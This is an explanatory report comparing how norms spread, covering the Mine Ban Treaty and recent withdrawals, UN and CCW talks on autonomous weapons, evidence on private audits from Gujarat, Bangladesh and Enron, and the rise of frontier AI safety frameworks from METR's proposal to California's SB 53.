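Austria wrote the first draft of the landmine treaty. Governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, with campaigners in the room. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote if governments couldn't all agree. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December.

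The NGOs supplied the evidence, the demand for a total ban, the publicity and much of the pressure on parliaments. They could not convene a diplomatic conference, change its voting rules or destroy an army's stocks. Axworthy's invitation was the step NGOs would have found hardest to replace, but he would have had little reason to issue it without five years of campaigning.

### Mines since 1997

The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although they can ask for more time to clear them. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, and most available figures come from the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report that the campaign started in 1999. The campaign has an interest in the treaty's success, but the Monitor also includes bad news.

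By one count, more than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still do or might. Open trade in mines between governments had almost stopped by the time the Mine Ban Treaty took effect. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which is the best evidence that the treaty changed behaviour, because few armies would have destroyed usable mines without it.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,300 in 2013 and 6,279 in 2024. These totals include victims of improvised mines and of other explosives left over from war. The early fall was due partly to the treaty and the clearance work it encouraged, and partly to the end of wars in countries such as Angola. Much of the later rise came from improvised mines in places like Afghanistan and Syria, often laid by armed groups that cannot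 join the treaty.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they hold most of the remaining stocks. But the United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of the treaty cite this as evidence that the norm influenced non-members, although the export ban came before the treaty. In November 2024, President Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a treaty member. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them for decades. If the norm has restrained non-members, it has mostly been when they gave up little by complying.

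European governments near Russia started to leave the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March, and Finland announced the same plan in April. All five gave formal notice that summer. Withdrawal takes six months, and Poland was the last of the five to leave, in February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also announced plans to produce mines again. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war.

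The threat from Russia explains much of the withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, but not all of it, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. Norway had hosted the negotiations in 1997, while Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. Every other member of the European Union already belonged by then, so the two countries may have joined more for their reputation than out of conviction. That would fit Finnemore and Sikkink's model. Governments that join for their reputation may also leave more readily when membership becomes a greater burden.

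The five governments left the landmine treaty openly and explained why, rather than secretly keeping mines. But they still gave up formal adoption of the ban, which had looked like the most secure part of the campaign's success. ThePrint describes the withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for the UN's 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects targets and uses force against them based on what its sensors detect, without a person choosing each target. A drone sent to search a valley and attack any tank it finds probably counts, but one that a pilot steers by video does not.

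Human Rights Watch published its first major report on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, began in April 2013. In 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter supporting a ban. By 2023, the campaign had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, according to nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*.

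The campaign against autonomous weapons could not point to large numbers of victims, because it wanted to stop the weapons before armies used them widely. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had set a precedent in 1995, when it banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them on a large scale. So a forum that works by consensus can ban a weapon in advance, at least if the major powers don't much want it.

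Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. At its 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed this outcome mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support.

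Campaigners and friendly governments then also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | a report by the UN Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | completed elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations |
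| October 2026 (committee stage) | 163 | 5 | 9 | negotiations |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the 2025 result from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 vote from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, which includes every UN member and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly.

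Small changes in the vote totals for resolutions on autonomous weapons mean little. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 votes in favour at the committee stage in November 2025, and less than a month later 164 states voted in favour in the full Assembly. The more important change is that the resolutions went from requesting a report to calling for negotiations, with hardly any loss of support.

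The governments whose agreement matters most did not all change their votes in the same way. The United States voted for the resolution in committee in 2023 and against it in 2026. Both times, Russia voted against it and China abstained. Israel went from abstaining to voting against it. India was one of five opponents in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

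### The 2026 talks

In 2023, the CCW gave a group of government experts until the 2026 review conference to report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had just asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The group finished on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), governments adopted by consensus a final text that characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

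To get consensus, the group let Russia, the United States and others remove references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the text from international law in general to the laws of war. A rule that leaves out design and predictability mostly applies once a weapon is in use, when it may be too late to change how the weapon behaves.

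By then 76 countries supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. That was 55% of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member could block negotiations.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and NGOs. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, no other country supported the objection. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. NGOs and the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

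The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend two years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus and will recommend whether it should be binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, and one campaigner quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* described the decision as "pushing the can down the road".

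Press reports disagree about some European governments' positions. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian's account, lists Britain, France and Germany among the military powers that preferred a non-binding deal. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Germany's stated position helps explain the difference. According to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, its foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that everyone could accept, but might also support another mandate. A government with that position can truthfully tell campaigners that it favours a treaty and still accept something weaker.

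The mandate is a step forward for the CCW, which until now had only asked its experts to discuss the subject or draft possible elements. But the step is very modest, because the group must agree by consensus and Russia or the United States can still block any binding text in 2028.

There is little sign so far that the campaign against autonomous weapons has changed how armies behave. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that experts know of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly, whereas campaigners say that armies have already used such weapons in a few places. Both claims are hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look the same as one that doesn't. Even if no army has used the weapons this way, the campaign may not be the reason, since commanders have their own reasons to distrust a machine that might attack their troops.

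Militaries are meanwhile using AI, including in Gaza and Iran, to find targets that humans then approve. The text the experts agreed on in September does not cover this practice. A person who has only a few seconds to approve each target may have little real control, so the main danger could come from weapons that technically keep a human in charge.

### The American declaration and the military AI summits

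Some governments preferred to promote norms of responsible use without any bans. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to develop and use military AI in line with international law and without undermining security or accountability. Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat* notes that the statement was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign.

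The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit. Governments that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, train the people who use them, test them thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments joined that November left this out. Nearly 60 countries, many of them American allies, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

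The declaration spread much faster than the proposed treaty, largely because governments had to commit to much less. The US Defense Department had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, before the campaign's launch and a decade before the declaration, so the declaration mostly extended existing American policy to other countries. It could still be useful if it led an army with no system for testing or legal review to adopt one. But governments do not have to report what they have done under the declaration, and there is no good public evidence of how many changed their practices after endorsing it.

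Later summits made little progress beyond the first. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", this time without China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the roughly 85 countries present supported the final statement, and the United States and China did not.

The American government also turned against similar efforts at the UN. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to arrange informal discussions on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States, Russia, Britain and France also voted against a resolution demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Those votes don't mean they want to hand the systems to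 AI, because the resolution also spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear-armed countries tend to dislike.

A norm promoted through state-led diplomacy can lose its main supporter after an election if it depends on one powerful government. The Stop Killer Robots campaign does not have this weakness and has made much the same demand since 2013, but it has never had a powerful government's diplomats to promote that demand.

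### Could campaigners repeat the Ottawa process?

After the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty to be negotiated outside the CCW. Campaigners and governments had taken that route with landmines in 1997 and in 2008 with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The votes at the UN suggest that such a treaty would attract many members.

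A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would probably change less than the landmine treaty did. Many ordinary armies had mines in 1997, so a treaty without the great powers could still get millions of them destroyed. The most advanced autonomous weapons will probably come from a few countries, and several of those would stay out. A treaty among the rest could still keep the weapons from spreading, discourage companies in member countries from making parts for them, and create a stigma that countries outside the treaty notice.

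Checking compliance would also be harder for autonomous weapons than for landmines. A government can invite journalists to watch it destroy its mines, but it can't easily prove that a drone will always wait for permission to fire. A software update might remove that step without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

Campaigners therefore have to choose between a weak agreement that includes the main military powers and a strong one that leaves them out. Price notes that weak agreements can grow stronger, as some environmental treaties have, but they can also lead governments to think they don't need to take international law seriously. He says researchers don't know how often weak agreements grow stronger. In 1996, the landmine campaign chose the strong agreement, but it had Canada as a host and was targeting a weapon that most armies could give up. No government has yet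 made an offer like Axworthy's for autonomous weapons.

### Are landmines a typical case?

Political scientist Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines why some causes get a global campaign while others, some just as serious, do not. Drawing on interviews and focus groups with staff of humanitarian and human rights organisations, she argues that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats tend to follow when the ICRC or Human Rights Watch takes up a cause, and the causes these gatekeepers decline usually stay obscure. They consider how bad the problem is, but also whether it fits their mandate, who else is working on it and whether a campaign could succeed.

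Autonomous weapons are one of her cases. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and several colleagues formed a committee to oppose them in 2009, but the large organisations showed little interest at first. The subject became a global campaign only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. Another of her cases, opposition to the circumcision of baby boys, never found a comparable sponsor. In a third, a small group made some progress in its campaign for armies to compensate civilians they harm in lawful attacks.

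Carpenter's findings suggest that landmines were a favourable case. The ICRC was already treating the victims, the injuries were easy to photograph and understand, and retired generals were willing to say that armies didn't need the weapon. A researcher who studies only famous campaigns will see many causes with advantages like these and few that gatekeepers turned down. Cluster munitions followed much the same path, with Norway in Canada's role, so landmines were not a complete exception. But both are poor guides to how an average cause will do. Gatekeepers also sometimes choose harder causes, such as autonomous weapons.

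Anti-vehicle mines also kill civilians long after wars end, but the 1997 treaty does not cover them. Armies value them more than anti-personnel mines because they can stop tanks. In the years after 2001, the United States, Denmark and some 30 other countries tried to tighten the CCW's rules on anti-vehicle mines. This state-led effort had a much more modest goal than the landmine campaign, since it did not seek a ban, but it failed in 2006 because several governments, including Russia, would not accept the new limits.

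## Do private standards and paid auditors change what companies do?

Private standards and audits can change what companies do, but companies that join a standard often change little, and auditors tend to go easy on companies that choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants there could no longer pick their own auditor, auditors reported nearly twice as many violations and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The plants had reason to care about the reports because a government regulator could shut plants down.

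### How a private standard spreads

A private standard usually spreads when customers require it of their suppliers. Suppose a Japanese carmaker decides to buy brake parts only from factories with a certificate for environmental management. A Brazilian supplier that wants the order hires an auditor, who visits the factory, checks its procedures against the standard and issues a certificate if they comply. If the supplier later loses the certificate, it loses the customer. The carmaker can therefore influence how a Brazilian factory operates, even though Japan's parliament has no authority to regulate it. The supplier may also start asking its own suppliers for the same certificate.

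The best-known standard of this kind is ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, launched in 1996. A certified company must have an environmental policy, set its own targets, train its staff and review its progress, but the standard doesn't limit how much the company may pollute. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries were certified, according to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

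Trade can spread environmental standards, although critics of globalisation had predicted that it would lower them because countries would relax their rules to compete for business. Prakash and Potoski's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if companies in their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Trade therefore doesn't encourage adoption in a country that sells mostly to buyers who ignore the standard.

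The number of certificates issued shows how widely companies have formally adopted a standard, but not whether they have changed their conduct. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club. Any number of members can share its good name without using it up, but a company that does the same work without joining gets less credit. Members therefore have a reason to do more than they would alone.

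Well-run facilities probably also find it easier to join, and researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. That makes it hard to treat ISO 14001 as an alternative to government, especially since the improvement in the American study was in compliance with public law.

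### A standard without inspectors

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

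Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code told companies to keep reducing their waste but did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

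King and Lenox tested the programme with the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated, for each facility:

$$\text{relative emissions} = \text{actual emissions} - \text{expected emissions}$$

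Expected emissions are what a facility of a given size, making a given type of product, would typically release in a given year. A company improves if its facilities' emissions fall relative to expected emissions.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter version compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. It showed no clear difference, but only the few companies that joined or left after 1990 could influence that result. It seems safest to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement, though it may have slowed it.

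Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Members of the programme kept improving at their old pace after 1990, but non-members began to improve faster. Campaigners and neighbours may have turned their attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at first, in which case they were cleaner in 1990 than they looked and had fewer easy cuts left to make.

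King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. If outsiders can't tell a careful member from a careless one, the careless one gets a good reputation without doing the work. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had fewer members, and they competed less with each other, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of the difference.

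The chemical association later made its programme stricter, with what the trade magazine Chemical Processing describes as "mandatory compliance and auditing features". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outside criticism backed by good data helped change a private standard, but this doesn't show that emissions fell as a result.

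### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors help only if they report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, a scheme created by the state's High Court has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed a new licence every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could work for the same plant for only three years in a row.

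But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

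- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

To see how auditors behaved under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had kept it. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59% of plants were over it. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, presumably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure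 a low one.

The next table shows the share of readings within the legal limit according to each source, for all the pollutants late in the second year. The shares are calculated from the researchers' model.

| System | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the false passes. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

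About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the result, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

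The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had more reason to cut pollution than slightly dirty ones, because an accurate report was more likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

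### How the reform changed the auditor's incentives

A rough calculation shows what an auditor stood to gain from inventing readings. The researchers estimate that measuring properly cost about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel, sampling and laboratory fees. The calculation assumes that inventing readings costs nothing. For the second year, it also assumes that an auditor who invents readings falls in the least accurate quarter, which earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and that one who measures properly falls in the most accurate half, which earned 52,500.

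| Auditor's profit per plant, in rupees | Old system | New system, first year | New system, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the readings | 24,000 | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Takes real readings | −2,000 | 19,000 | 26,500 |
| Gain from inventing | 26,000 | 26,000 | 8,500 |

Under the old system, an honest auditor lost money and would probably lose the client as well. In the first year of the reform, inventing readings still saved an auditor 26,000 rupees, but the plant could no longer replace an auditor for being honest, and a re-check might expose false readings. Auditors reported more pollution under the new system from the start, so these changes seem to have mattered even before accuracy affected anyone's pay. Reported pollution jumped again when the bonuses began, but this is weaker evidence that the bonuses worked, because they started for every auditor in the new system at once.

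Even in the second year, cheating earned an auditor an extra 8,500 rupees per plant, so the bonus alone was not enough to deter it. The bonus and the fear of exclusion together could be. If exclusion would cost an auditor the next year's honest profit of 26,500 rupees per plant, cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of exclusion passes 8,500 ÷ 26,500, or about 32%. Re-checks made discovery likely. An auditor who faked ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a re-check, had an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The experiment's rules did not threaten exclusion, but an auditor could reasonably have expected it.

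The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so their separate effects are unknown. They argue that the parts depend on each other, and the calculation supports this. Higher pay would not have discouraged cheating without re-checks, and plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor if auditors had not been randomly assigned. The experiment also lasted only two years, and given more time the colleges might have started taking bribes too. About three in ten plants under each system submitted no audit.

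By the researchers' own very tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

### What factory auditors find

Auditors of working conditions have similar incentives. Many Western brands want their suppliers to pass a "social audit", which checks for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines the records of a large auditing company, which according to Human Rights Watch cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

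Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- someone on the team had audited the factory before
- the auditors had less training or experience
- the whole team was male

These are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. A factory may have fixed its problems by the time an auditor returns, and a supplier that pays for its own audit may be confident of passing. Buyers may also send their most experienced auditors to the factories that worry them most. But the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where researchers randomly chose which plants lost control of the auditor's fee. Auditors also told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones orally or in a separate email to keep them out of the report.

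The findings on training and gender suggest that payment is only part of the problem, because even an independent auditor can miss violations. A worker who has been sexually harassed may be more willing to tell a female auditor, and an inexperienced auditor may not recognise a second set of wage records. A buyer who counts only how many factories pass can't tell whether a factory passed because it met the standard or because the auditor missed something.

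### Before and after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under a voluntary scheme that Western buyers used, but their checklist did not cover the strength of the building. Workers had noticed large cracks in the walls the day before. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, while factory managers ordered the garment workers back inside.

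Under the voluntary audits, a brand could read a bad report, keep it secret and go on ordering shirts. In May 2013, global trade unions and a first group of mostly European brands signed a contract to change this, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Engineers who worked for the Accord rather than the factories inspected the buildings and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out.

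The unions could take a brand that broke the Accord to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. By the Accord's own count, factories had completed more than four-fifths of the required repairs when its first term ended in 2018. That record is far better than the voluntary audits'. But the collapse also brought intense publicity and changes in Bangladeshi law, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the binding contract.

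The best causal evidence comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which several North American companies, including Walmart and Target, formed instead of joining the Accord. The Alliance gave unions much less power than the Accord did. For five years, the multinationals and the government divided responsibility for overseeing safety in the industry, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*. The multinationals' responsibilities included enforcing a 2013 change to the labour law that required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers.

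For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers on an experiment in 84 supplier factories to test whether the buyers' enforcement made a difference. The law applied to all 84, but the Alliance at first enforced it in only 41, which Boudreau had chosen at random.

Enforcement made factories more likely to obey the law on committees. This led to a small but statistically significant improvement in safety, according to VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*. Columbia Business School's *Improving Workplace Safety* reports no detectable loss of efficiency at the factories, which weakens the common argument that suppliers can't afford to comply.

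The experiment measures what happens when powerful customers enforce a law that the government has passed but not fully enforced. Every factory was already an Alliance supplier, so the experiment does not compare the Alliance with the Accord, or either of them with no programme. The law had less effect without the buyers' enforcement, and the buyers had not been demanding the committees before the law required them. Private enforcement also misses factories without American buyers, such as a workshop that sews shirts for the Dhaka market, so Columbia Business School recommends building up the government's capacity to enforce the law across the whole industry.

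### Arthur Andersen and the boiler inspectors

Financial audits have a longer history, and the law requires them of companies listed on the stock market. They did not stop Enron, an American energy company, from hiding its debts before it went bankrupt in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

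The Andersen partners who dealt with Enron had a more immediate interest in keeping a valuable client happy than in protecting the firm's reputation, even though a big firm has many other clients to lose. Andersen lost those clients and went out of business within a year of Enron's collapse.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client and created a board to inspect auditors. Congress did not adopt a proposal to make companies change their auditor regularly, although three former heads of the stock market regulator supported it. Companies still hire and pay the firms that audit them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no audit market that worked differently. People who want audits of AI developers now worry about the same problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026)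 calls for other ways to pay for those audits.

Boiler inspection had a more promising start. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, the German inspection bodies that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

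The members paid for the inspections, as Enron paid for its audits. But a body that both inspects and insures a boiler has to pay if it explodes, so a lenient inspection can lose it money. The owners also had good reason to want accurate inspections, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own factory and kill their own workers. It is unclear how many explosions the association prevented, since boilers were also becoming safer for other reasons.

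### When audits changed conduct

Audits and inspections changed conduct, or plausibly did, when the inspector could afford to report a fault and the company could not afford to ignore it. The arrangements that achieved this came from different places:

| Case | Why the inspector could be strict | What a bad result could cost | Who imposed these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in Gujarat | The plant could not choose, pay or dismiss the auditor | Closure or loss of electricity | A state court and the regulator, with researchers designing the reform |
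| Safety committees in Bangladesh | The inspectors answered to the buyers | Orders from foreign brands | The buyers, enforcing a government law |
| American nuclear plants | The institute worked for the whole industry | A shutdown | The industry, with a federal regulator behind it |
| German boilers | The association insured what it inspected | An explosion | The boiler owners |

The first two rows are based on experiments, the third mostly on one scholar's judgement and the fourth on a plausible history. Only the boiler owners imposed strict inspection on themselves largely on their own, and they were the people most likely to suffer if inspection failed. A textile plant that pollutes a river passes most of the harm to people downstream, and the danger in the Rana Plaza factories fell mainly on the workers, not the owners. In cases like these, companies had little incentive to pay for an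 inspector who might find problems until a government or a major customer gave them a reason to.

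## How have safety norms for frontier AI spread so far?

The norm that AI developers should publish a safety framework went from an NGO's proposal to California law in two years. Most leading American developers now have a framework, and at least one company says it added safeguards because of its framework. But several companies have weakened their promise to stop if safeguards fall behind, which was the most demanding part of the proposal. Government declarations on AI attracted many more signatories than the frameworks did, but led to less change.

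### From an NGO's proposal to law

The proposal came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states five things: which capabilities it could not handle safely with its current precautions, what those precautions are, how it will test for the capabilities, what it will do if it finds them, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

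Suppose tests show that a model could guide someone with little training through making a bioweapon. The developer would have to keep users from getting that help and keep thieves from copying the model. If it couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would not release the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't secure the model against theft, it would also stop building more models with that capability until it could.

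METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found something alarming. Early reactions were mixed. In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, elifland (2023) collected one post that called the policies "pauses done right" and another that called them "risk management done wrong". METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation.

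Anthropic published the first policy of this kind a week before METR's explanation appeared. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Other developers and then governments followed:

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
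| September 2023 | METR and Anthropic | METR proposed the policy and Anthropic adopted one | Yes |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Published similar frameworks | Yes |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul | Promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks | Yes |
| July 2025 | The European Commission, with outside experts | Published a Code of Practice that includes a safety framework | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |
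| September 2025 | California | Passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it | No, from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York | Passed the RAISE Act, a similar law | No, from January 2027 |

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their safety frameworks within a few months of its own. That slightly understates the gap for DeepMind, whose framework came eight months after Anthropic's and days before the Seoul summit.

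According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only those three of the sixteen companies had detailed policies before the summit. In Seoul, the sixteen also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the days before the Paris summit.

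Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published the framework they promised, including ten of the original sixteen, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR listed separately. METR listed no framework from a company that had not signed. This suggests that signing made a difference, although companies that already planned to publish a framework had the least reason to refuse to sign.

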